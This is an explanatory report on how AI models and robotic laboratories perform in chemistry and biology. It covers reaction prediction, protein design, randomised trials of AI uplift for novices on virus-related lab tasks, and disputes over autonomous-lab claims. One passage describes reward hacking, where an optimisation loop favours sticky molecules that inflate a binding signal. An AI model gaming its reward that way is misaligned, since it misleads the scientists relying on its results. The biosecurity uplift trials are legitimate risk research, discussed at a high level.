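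Chemists usually add filters by hand to exclude groups of atoms that cause trouble. According to Tyrin and colleagues, these filters let through many reactions that fail and block some that would work. Listing every cause of failure is hard, and each new reaction type needs a fresh set of rules.

Searching for a route makes the problem worse. Suppose a program considers 1,000 possible steps, of which only 100 would work. It correctly accepts 90 of those and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 900, which is 45 steps. Although it judges single steps very well, a third of the steps it accepts will fail. A route made of three accepted steps would work from beginning to end only about 30% of the time. Programs also tend to favour short routes, and including an impossible reaction can make a route shorter.

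Programs that generate steps freely, rather than choosing them from templates, can also invent reactions. Molecule.one, a start-up that won a $1 million competition in 2025 with its route-planning software, reports that other systems it tested produced several such hallucinations and its own produced none. The organisers were more cautious, crediting the company with a "relative lack" of them. Chemists can remove steps that look absurd by reading through a route, but the more serious mistakes are steps that look reasonable, which chemists discover only when they try them.

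### Data made for the purpose

If failed reactions missing from the data and inconsistent records cause much of the trouble, a company can run its own reactions and keep every result. The best evidence that this works comes from companies that sell the resulting molecules or software, so it should be read with some caution.

In *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction Campaign?* (2025), Molecule.one describes running more than 300,000 reactions, most of them in volumes of 10–100 microlitres. By October 2025 its laboratory was running 12,000 a week. The company used a wide range of starting materials and only a few sets of conditions, so that the model would have to learn about molecules rather than one small grid of experiments. Commercial software couldn't reliably interpret the measurements for so many new products, so the company trained its own models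 to do it.

Molecule.one tested its model's predictions on 100 Suzuki couplings. To make this a test on new substrates, it had removed every reaction containing any of the test's starting materials from the training data. Three chemists with PhD-level training also predicted which couplings would give a yield above 10%. Of the half that the chemists rated most likely to work, 60% did, compared with 87.1% of the half that the model rated highest. A random choice would have given 50%.

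This is a large difference on a fair kind of test, but some details are unclear. No whole number of successes out of 50 gives 87.1%, so the company may have averaged several runs or divided the reactions slightly differently. The 10% threshold is also low. Reaching it in a tiny well is a useful first sign of activity, but a 10% yield would be disappointing in most steps of a long synthesis. Three chemists is also a small sample, especially if they seldom work with the kinds of molecule in the test.

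The company also reports a 90% success rate in its first big project, in which it made a collection of compounds for a biotechnology firm using reactions planned by its models. This measure is closer to what a customer needs. However, Molecule.one doesn't say how many compounds the project included or what counted as a success, and a model can reach 90% partly by choosing easy reactions. In the title of an October 2026 post, listed on its page *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, the company claims that its system, Maria, predicts outcomes up to three times more accurately than GPT-6 Astra. "Up to" suggests that this is the most favourable comparison. If the advantage holds more generally, it is evidence that a model with excellent scientific reasoning still lacks something that reaction data provides. During 2026 the company also used Maria with general language models in two reaction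 discoveries.

onepot has taken a similar approach, with an AI agent called Phil that designs experiments, runs them on robots and analyses the results. Tyrin and colleagues, who are all employees of the company, describe a catalogue of 3.4 billion molecules that it offers to make on demand using seven types of reaction. Nearly all of these exist only as predictions. The company combined purchasable starting materials by computer, then used models to remove combinations that were unlikely to work.

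The models learned from very large general datasets, the company's own miniature reactions, and a smaller number of full-scale syntheses, which gave the least noisy and most relevant data. Adding the company's own data raised accuracy for amide coupling from 55% to 77%. The models removed a particularly large share of the Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, the type that Neves and colleagues studied, because these are more sensitive.

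The share of a customer's compounds that arrive depends on how often the candidate reactions work, as well as on the model's accuracy. If a model has an accuracy of 77% on a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, and recognises both equally well, about 93% of the reactions it selects will work when 80% of the candidates would work anyway. If only 20% would work, the figure falls to about 46%. A moderately accurate model can therefore support a reliable service, as long as the company sticks to reactions that usually work.

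The paper gives no overall success rate, although one is promised in the abstract, but it does describe some completed orders. In the first, the company made all 50 compounds within 12 business days. A later order of 52 compounds took nine business days and needed extensive adjustment of the conditions. In the fastest, the company delivered 30 compounds in five business days. These examples show that the platform can produce the compounds ordered, but not how often it fails, because a company can choose which orders to describe. The company also often tries more than one route to the same compound, so some reactions may have failed before a compound was delivered.

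onepot did check what it had made. It took hydrogen NMR spectra of 24 compounds, and all 24 were consistent with the expected structures. The check was worthwhile, because the company's routine method relies on mass, which can't distinguish isomers. In one amide the routine measurement found a single peak, suggesting 100% purity, while the NMR spectrum also showed what was probably leftover starting material and put the purity at about 95.4%. A model trained only on the routine measurement would have learned that this reaction gave a perfectly clean product.

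Neves and colleagues combined published small-scale experiments with new ones and report substantially better predictions for substrates outside the training data. They also confirmed some of the model's recommended conditions at the bench. The model trained on 11,669 couplings estimates its own uncertainty, which helps flag reactions unlike those in its training data. Using these estimates to choose the most informative experiments reduced the data it needed by 80%. Purpose-built data narrows the gap between prediction and experiment for common reaction types, but a new type of reaction needs new experiments. So far, the companies' evidence comes mostly from short syntheses.

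### What a low hit rate costs

A prediction doesn't have to be right very often to be useful. In biology, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding.

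According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program, reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. As in chemistry, success was much more common close to a known example. When OpenAI's models redesigned only the binding loops of six small antibodies that already bound their targets, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound.

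At 10.9%, a laboratory needs about nine designs for each one that binds. The chance of at least one hit in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the hit rate. With p = 0.109, testing 26 designs gives a 95% chance of at least one hit. Laboratories can make many small proteins in parallel by nearly the same procedure, so this is often a modest expense. The same applies to microlitre chemistry: if only a tenth of Molecule.one's reactions worked, it would still find 1,200 successful ones a week.

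Hit rates for individual targets varied widely around the average, however. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the hits for each target as 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each, the rates ranged from 28% to 1.6%, and at the lowest rate a laboratory would need to test about 190 designs for a 95% chance of a hit. A single hit is also less convincing than several, because a test that wrongly flagged just 1% of non-binding designs would produce at least one false hit among 63 of them nearly half the time. Hits therefore need more careful confirmation when the hit rate is low. Binding is also only the first property that a useful drug needs.

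A low hit rate is a bigger problem when each attempt takes a lot of work. If every test required a three-week synthesis, nine attempts would take one chemist more than six months. Late in a long synthesis, a chemist may be able to make only two attempts, which give a 21% chance of success at a hit rate of 10.9%. That chemist would do better with an ordinary reaction that works 90% of the time, provided the 90% comes from a record that includes the failures.

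## Randomised trials of people using AI in a laboratory

Trained chemists or robots carried out most of the predicted reactions. A harder test of a model is whether its advice lets untrained people do work they would otherwise fail at. Researchers call the amount that access to an AI system improves people's performance *uplift*. The fairest way to measure it is a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance. The largest such trial in a wet lab is about biology, because its organisers wanted to know whether AI could help amateurs make dangerous viruses.

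### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were among the best at the time, and they ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial lasted 39 four-hour sessions.

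All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. Their only laboratory training was in safety. For each task, they were given only a goal, such as keeping a batch of human cells alive and growing. They had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The trial therefore tested planning and executing together. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

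There were five tasks, and the main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three of the core ones.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
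| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The groups in the last row differ by one person, with four people completing the core tasks with models and five without them. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, so the change can't have been made to favour either group.

In biology at least, the models of mid-2025 did not make novices reliable at laboratory work. About 95% of the novices who had access to them did not finish the core tasks, though more than two thirds managed to grow cells.

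Success was also concentrated in a few people. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus, so if success at DNA assembly and virus production were unrelated, about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks, but nine did across the groups. In the cell task, scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with nearly twice the odds of success, while earlier biology experience made no detectable difference. However, all the participants were novices, so their experience varied little, and only 127 of them took the reasoning test. The result is therefore only mild evidence that the general reasoning ability of the person doing the work helps at the bench.

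### What a trial of this size could detect

If the models made no difference, a result at least this good for them would occur by chance about 76% of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that models raised the completion rate. It is also only weak evidence that they didn't, because so few people finished.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more participants to finish. They chose the group sizes by assuming that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters were less optimistic but still predicted 12% and 27%.

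The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power in a test for improvement at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the completion rate without models and p₂ is the rate with them. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If models doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, then

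n = 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 250

The table gives the numbers for other effects.

| Effect of models | Completion rate with models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times | 9.4% | about 1,180 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 250 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | about 78 |

With groups of 76 and 77 people, the trial was about big enough to detect a tripling. By the same formula, it had only about a 39% chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect. They also used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the test the formula assumes and would raise the 250 to about 280.

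Five people in the internet group finished, so 13 in the model group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. If ten had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the trial would still have reported "no significant difference".

The trial is evidence against a large effect. If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, the model group would have the lower rate in only about 6% of trials like this one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with considerable harm, no effect or a fairly large benefit.

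### Progress short of the finish

More people succeeded at growing cells than at any other core task, so that comparison is more sensitive. The model group did better, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But leaving out the others weakens the protection that random assignment gives, and four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of at least one false positive. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial.

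Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the data from all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is a reasonable best guess but not a confirmed effect.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached every step except the last one in DNA assembly. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead reappears at later steps. Still, models probably helped novices get started. A separate analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the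 task, that models helped people get further.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The model group could divide its votes among several models, so this doesn't prove that YouTube was more useful than all of them combined. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without models increasingly believed they were missing out.

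### Similar models, written tasks

A study published in the same month, using many of the same models, found a much bigger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that could take up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted without AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

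The study has weaker controls than the Active Site trial. Ten participants did the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. A few people found some of the questions posted online.

The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the paper describes the largest improvement on any one set as about fourfold, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 1.42 from the laboratory. A 4.16-fold increase in the odds would have raised completion of the core laboratory tasks from 6.6% to about 23%, or 17 people in the model group, but only four finished them.

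The contrast is good evidence that the models of 2025 knew enough biology to be useful and that novices could benefit from them. In a written task, the novice may only have to recognise the model's answer and submit it, whereas in a laboratory the same answer has to be followed by several days' work, any part of which can fail. But the problems in the two studies also differed, so the physical work may not explain the whole gap.

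### Hands, wrong answers, prompting and time

The popularity of YouTube supports the obvious explanation, that novices lacked hand skill, because a video can show movements that text describes badly. The results for the separate tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells look healthy, both classic examples of tacit knowledge. Yet most novices managed it, and it was the core task with the clearest sign of help from models. Assembling DNA, where the model group did slightly worse, begins with a puzzle that people can solve entirely on a computer. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection against biological misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this judgement on their own experience as scientists, but the cell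 results are consistent with it.

There is more direct evidence that the models gave wrong answers. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials for DNA assembly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

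Of the 77 people in the model group, 17 never requested materials, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, and 29 had a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count of 56. People who planned well may also have been better at the practical work, so correcting the other people's plans might not have raised their success rate to 41%. Execution was an obstacle as well as planning, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

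Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift, especially in DNA assembly. Practical failures would remain even with better plans, although a better model might help people work out what went wrong.

Poor prompting probably contributed too. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so some novices must have failed to ask for good answers or to use them. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but this is only weak evidence against the prompting explanation, because people who are struggling may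 ask more questions.

With more time, more people would surely have finished, but the gap between the groups might not have widened. The model group was ahead at most intermediate steps, and some of its members could have gone on to finish. The internet group, though, might have caught up at growing cells, where part of the models' advantage was speed.

### Later trials, and the lack of one in chemistry

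Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems and employs one of the trial's authors, proposes running such trials about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

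No group, including Active Site, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI companies, seems to have published a randomised wet-lab trial with 2026 models. AISI has reported more encouraging results than Active Site's, from earlier models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. Writing a procedure is planning, so this agrees with the computer-based study. AISI also says that novices with a model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping troubleshoot experiments. Those claims are about carrying out experiments, and they count against a pessimistic reading of the Active Site trial. However, they come from internal studies and are hard to weigh without the number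 of participants and the success rates.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a later trial of similar size, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Computers carry out the work in that field, so the results would provide little evidence about handling materials.

There also seems to be no published randomised trial of people doing chemistry with AI. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing chemistry procedures, which is again a planning task. The contractor Signature Science (2026) says it designs tests of uplift in chemical as well as biological laboratories, but announced no results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* mentions chemical synthesis as a possible subject for a future trial.

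The nearest substitute for a randomised trial is a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on how researchers use AI. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the report found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Google and Google DeepMind develop AI, so they have no obvious reason to play down its benefits. But the report isn't a trial, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between researchers or kinds of work.

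The biology results may not carry over exactly to chemistry. Novices might find a short, well-tested synthesis easier than keeping cells alive for weeks, but a long synthesis harder. A chemistry trial could also be more sensitive if it measured yield, because recording only pass or fail loses much of that information. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power, about 50 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in yield. That advantage would shrink if most of the novices made no product.

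## Robotic laboratories: what they do unaided and where they fail

Robots could supply the manual skill that the novices in the Active Site trial lacked. They don't get tired, and a liquid-handling robot fills the last well of a 96-well plate as accurately as the first. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each new experiment based on the results of the last, so work can in principle continue overnight with nobody present. If such laboratories could carry out any plan a model wrote, the forecast that mathematical skill will soon be enough for chemistry would be much more plausible.

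### Once round the loop

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the solvent and temperature that give the best yield of an amide. Software first has to choose an experiment. Many laboratories use a Bayesian optimiser, which estimates the yield μ(x) for every untried set of conditions x, along with the uncertainty σ(x) of that estimate. One common rule is to run the experiment with the highest value of

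μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ is a number that a person sets. Suppose the program expects 60% in toluene, give or take 5, and 50% in an unfamiliar solvent, give or take 20. With κ = 1 the scores are 65 and 70, so the program tries the unfamiliar solvent, which might turn out to be much better. With κ = 0.5 the scores are 62.5 and 60, and it stays with toluene.

Next, software has to translate the choice into commands for particular machines. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, explain why this is harder than it sounds. Some centrifuges take a speed and others a force, and the conversion depends on the rotor:

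RCF = 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × r × N²

Here RCF is the force as a multiple of gravity, r is the rotor's radius in centimetres and N is its speed in turns per minute. At 3,000 turns per minute, a 10 cm rotor gives about 1,000 times gravity and a 15 cm rotor about 1,500, so the same command has different effects in laboratories with different rotors. Some devices also signal when they have finished a step, while others signal as soon as they receive the command. A program that treats both kinds alike may send a robot arm to collect a tube that is still spinning.

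The robot then dispenses the reagents, a heater keeps them at the chosen temperature, and an instrument measures the product. Software interprets the measurement, for instance by converting the area of a peak into a yield. The optimiser adds the yield to its data, revises its estimates and chooses the next conditions. A mistake anywhere in the loop affects later choices. If an air bubble halves the dose of one reagent, the optimiser receives a low yield for conditions that may be excellent, and it moves its search elsewhere. The software also cannot undo a bad step, because the reagents have been used up.

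In 2023, Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University brought a language model into this loop with Coscientist, an agent based on GPT-4 that could search the web, read equipment manuals and write code for a liquid-handling robot. When the chemists asked for two palladium-catalysed couplings, Coscientist chose the reagents, wrote the robot's program and corrected a wrong command after consulting the manual. Measurements confirmed that both products had formed. However, people moved the plates between machines by hand, and both reactions were already in textbooks.

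### Liquids, powders and night-time repairs

Robots are well suited to dispensing liquids into plates because a pump can meter the liquid by volume and the wells are always in the same places. Most large reaction datasets come from this kind of work, including Molecule.one's dataset of 300,000 microlitre-scale reactions.

Agents are also good at long series of measurements. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026), Bauer, Whalen and colleagues gave an agent brief instructions to study how electrons move through very thin layers of molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor. In campaigns of up to six days, the agent planned the measurements, operated the refrigerated instruments, analysed the data and wrote a report. This is physics, though, and the agent did not have to make the devices it measured.

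Powders are much harder for robots to handle because they clump, pick up static charge and jam in narrow openings. Sticky solids cling to equipment, and a product that crystallises in a flow reactor, which pumps a mixture through thin tubing, can block the tube. The amide synthesis from *Organic Syntheses* includes several such obstacles. A robot could easily dispense the benzylamine, and an automatic spectrometer could record the NMR spectrum. But the robot would also have to pack an extractor with calcium hydride, flame-dry an awkwardly shaped flask, find the boundary between two murky layers and scrape damp crystals off a filter. Machines can do some jobs of this kind, such as running a purification column, but usually only after a person has prepared and loaded the sample.

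Robots can handle powders if engineers build the whole laboratory around them. The Department of Energy's *New Approach to Materials Synthesis* (2025) describes a robotic laboratory that mixes powders in a mill, heats them in an oven and examines the products with X-rays. The laboratory obtained purer products for 32 of 35 target materials with a new method of choosing the starting powders.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, another laboratory of this kind, works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). But when a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting material runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. In the early days, the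 staff attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

Interruptions like these are hard to avoid when a procedure has many steps. If each of 250 operations works 99% of the time, the whole run finishes without a fault only about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per operation, it finishes 78% of the time, and reaching 95% requires about 99.98% per operation. A human chemist makes slips far more often than that but notices most of them and corrects them without thinking of them as failures.

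A jam sets off an alarm, but other faults may not. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint about biology, lists contamination, mixed-up samples and gradual drift among these. If a pipette starts to deliver 5% too little, for example, the laboratory sends no alert and goes on producing results, and someone has to notice that they are wrong.

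### Forty-one new materials, or none

The A-Lab's best-known problem was confirming what it had made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days of continuous operation, during which the laboratory tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had picked out as likely to be stable. Software planned the recipes and interpreted the results, and the A-Lab reported success with 41 of the compounds, or 71%. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and its abstract called the products "novel compounds".

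The evidence for each product was its X-ray diffraction pattern. Atoms in a crystal repeat at regular intervals and scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing peaks whose positions and heights help to identify the structure. Identification is harder when two metals can swap places. In an *ordered* compound each metal has its own positions, whereas in a *disordered* one the metals share the same positions at random. Calculations usually start from ordered structures because they require a specific atom at each position.

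Furnaces tend to favour disorder. If two metals in equal amounts mix at random over the same positions, the entropy rises by R ln 2 for each mole of positions. At 1,200 K this lowers the free energy by

RT ln 2 = 0.001987 × 1,200 × 0.693 ≈ 1.65 kcal/mol

An ordered arrangement must therefore be lower in energy than the random one by more than 1.65 kcal/mol to be favored at that temperature. Energy errors of about this size can spoil a predicted product ratio.

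Ordering usually adds peaks to the diffraction pattern, but these can be very faint. Electrons scatter the X-rays, and metals close together in the periodic table have similar numbers of electrons. Chromium has 24 and iron has 26. In the simplest crystal made of equal parts of the two, the added peaks would be roughly (26 − 24)²/(26 + 24)², or 0.16%, as strong as the main ones. Software that looks for the best match to an ordered structure could easily misidentify a disordered material as ordered.

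In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the reported successes and concluded that two thirds of them, about 27 compounds, were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also criticised the automatic interpretation of the diffraction patterns. According to Chemistry World's *All lab automated research articles*, they concluded that the laboratory had failed to make new materials.

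Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied to these concerns in *Author Correction*, about two years after the original paper. They wrote that readers had misread "novel", which meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion for 36 and judging four inconclusive. Referees reviewed the new analysis, and "inorganic" replaced "novel" in the paper's title.

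The critics were right about novelty. The misunderstanding was hardly the readers' fault, since most would take "novel compounds" to mean compounds that nobody had made before. The two sides still largely disagree about identification. The critics doubted the identification of about 27 products, but the correction withdrew only four. The re-analysis benefited from human judgement and outside review, but it used the same kind of evidence, and the four doubtful cases are doubtful because X-ray diffraction alone can't settle them. A different method would be more convincing, such as neutron diffraction, which often distinguishes neighbouring metals much better.

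Even by the corrected figures, the laboratory made 36 of the remaining 57 targets, or 63%, in under three weeks. That is impressive powder handling, but people had to recheck the automatic identifications one by one, which took far longer than the experiments. Xu and colleagues recommend counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, and the A-Lab was fast mainly at attempting experiments.

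Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a plan for the field published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that verifying discoveries is now harder than producing candidates. In July 2026 they knew of no system that had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. They add that several of the best-funded companies have published little reviewed evidence of what their laboratories can do.

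### Google's protein-binding agents

Several projects in 2026 put newer models in charge of real experiments. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, an October announcement, describes agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to design more. The work is in biology and includes a framework called VERID. Google reports proteins that bind to cancer targets at single-digit nanomolar concentrations, which is tight binding. The fraction of the target that a binder occupies is

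c / (c + K)

where c is the concentration of free binder and K, the dissociation constant, measures how easily the two come apart. With K at 5 nanomolar, a binder at 5 nanomolar occupies half of the target and at 50 nanomolar about 91%.

Binding tests can give false signals because a molecule can stick to the plastic or other parts of the test as well as to the protein. Chemists usually check for this by repeating the measurement without the protein to see whether the signal disappears.

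Controls matter even more in an automatic loop. If the software selects for the highest signal and molecules can raise it just by being sticky, each round will favor stickier molecules. This is a form of reward hacking, the problem that led DeepSeek to avoid trained graders. The announcement's subtitle calls Google's work "building blocks for autonomous wet labs", so people presumably still do a good deal to connect them.

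### Three semiconductors at the first attempt

Google has also tested its Co-Scientist on materials. Co-Scientist is a group of cooperating agents based on Gemini and is unrelated to Carnegie Mellon's Coscientist. Schmidgall (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, reports that Gemini planned the growth of three semiconductors, each a single layer of molecules thick: molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. The method was chemical vapour deposition, in which hot vapours react on a surface to form a solid film. All three semiconductors grew at the first attempt.

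Haozhe Wang, a materials scientist at Duke University, ran the furnace work with his group. In *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, a Chinese interview with Wang, 孙 (2026) reports that a student had expected to need several more months of reading and trials. Published recipes often depend on one laboratory's equipment, modifications and habits, so the group gave Gemini details of its own furnace along with the literature. It then chose settings that this furnace could achieve.

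This is some of the best evidence that a model's reading can replace trial and error at the bench. Wenbin Kang of City University of Hong Kong, who commented on the work, contrasted it with Bayesian optimisation, which needs many experiments to reach good conditions. He thinks efficiency could improve tenfold or more if the result holds up. But three successes in three attempts is a very small sample. Even a true success rate of 37% would produce three in a row about 5% of the time. All three materials also have a large literature, and nobody gave the same task to an experienced grower for comparison.

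The group's attempt at a less familiar material, an MXene, went more slowly. MXenes are layered compounds of metals with carbon or nitrogen. The usual route to the one Wang wanted starts from titanium tetrachloride, which reacts violently with air. The system suggested using hexachloroethane instead, a powder much easier to handle, and then generated more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments, the researchers saw the characteristic signal they were looking for. The product is layered and resembles the intended MXene, but Schmidgall reports that its atomic structure still needs confirmation.

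People remained essential in both projects. Wang described the process in an interview as collaboration between people and AI from beginning to end, not a full closed loop. Jiaheng Zhang of the National University of Singapore, another outside commentator, wants to see whether the method can move from single successes to consistent ones, and whether it works on other materials and equipment.

### Protein by the plateful

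Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a large automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, in which the contents of broken-up cells make a protein. The laboratory's robots tested the mixtures, and the model used the results to design the next round. The companies reported that, after more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method.

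The task suited robots well because all the ingredients were liquids, the reactions took place in plates, and the test protein glowed, so a machine could measure the yield from its light. People still prepared and loaded the reagents and improved the procedure. The lower cost applied to only one protein. With so many attempts, an ordinary optimiser might also have found a cheaper mixture, so the result is better evidence for the value of fast, repeated experiments than for GPT-5's reasoning.

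Each such project needs a connection between the model and the machines. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider progress on shared interfaces the most concrete change in the field over the previous year, citing the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to reach tools and data. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is an attempt to standardise the connection between models and physical equipment. At the University of Michigan, Yang and colleagues replaced a battery laboratory's device-specific scripts with short descriptions of the desired experiment, which software checks and converts into commands. They used the system in a real experiment to measure how well a liquid conducts ions. Such standards reduce the work of translating instructions into machine commands, but somebody still has to fit a centrifuge's rotor, balance the tubes and enter the right radius.

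### The Toronto laboratory that extends itself

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto, is the most ambitious attempt to automate the engineering. It used GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 49 of 50 physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. Its agents used photographs, the machines' model numbers and their software interfaces to build a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the laboratory in which they could rehearse robot movements. They then developed the skills each experiment required and tried them on the real equipment.

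The main demonstration was a synthesis of cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow. The experiment tested 48 combinations of acidity and the amounts of a stabilising molecule and the sulfur source. The table shows who or what did each part, and includes two operations that the group tried only on a computer.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Making the buffers and stock solutions | People, in a fume hood |
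| Filling the source plate | People, with pipettes |
| Approving the plan | A person |
| Preparing the 96-well reaction plate | Liquid-handling robot, 236 commands |
| Moving, sealing and loading the plate | Robot arm and sealing machine, 19 stages |
| Heating and measuring for eight hours | Plate reader |
| Dispensing powders into vials | Simulation only |
| Carrying samples between floors of a building | Simulation only |

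The brightest wells were at pH 10, the highest value tested, and the brightest one was still getting brighter after eight hours. An obvious next step would be to try a higher pH and a longer time, but Bai and colleagues describe only one plate, so this experiment did not test whether the system could choose well again. The glow is consistent with quantum dots but doesn't directly show the crystals' size or composition. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026), based partly on an interview with the researchers, explains that the purpose was to test the laboratory, not to find a new material.

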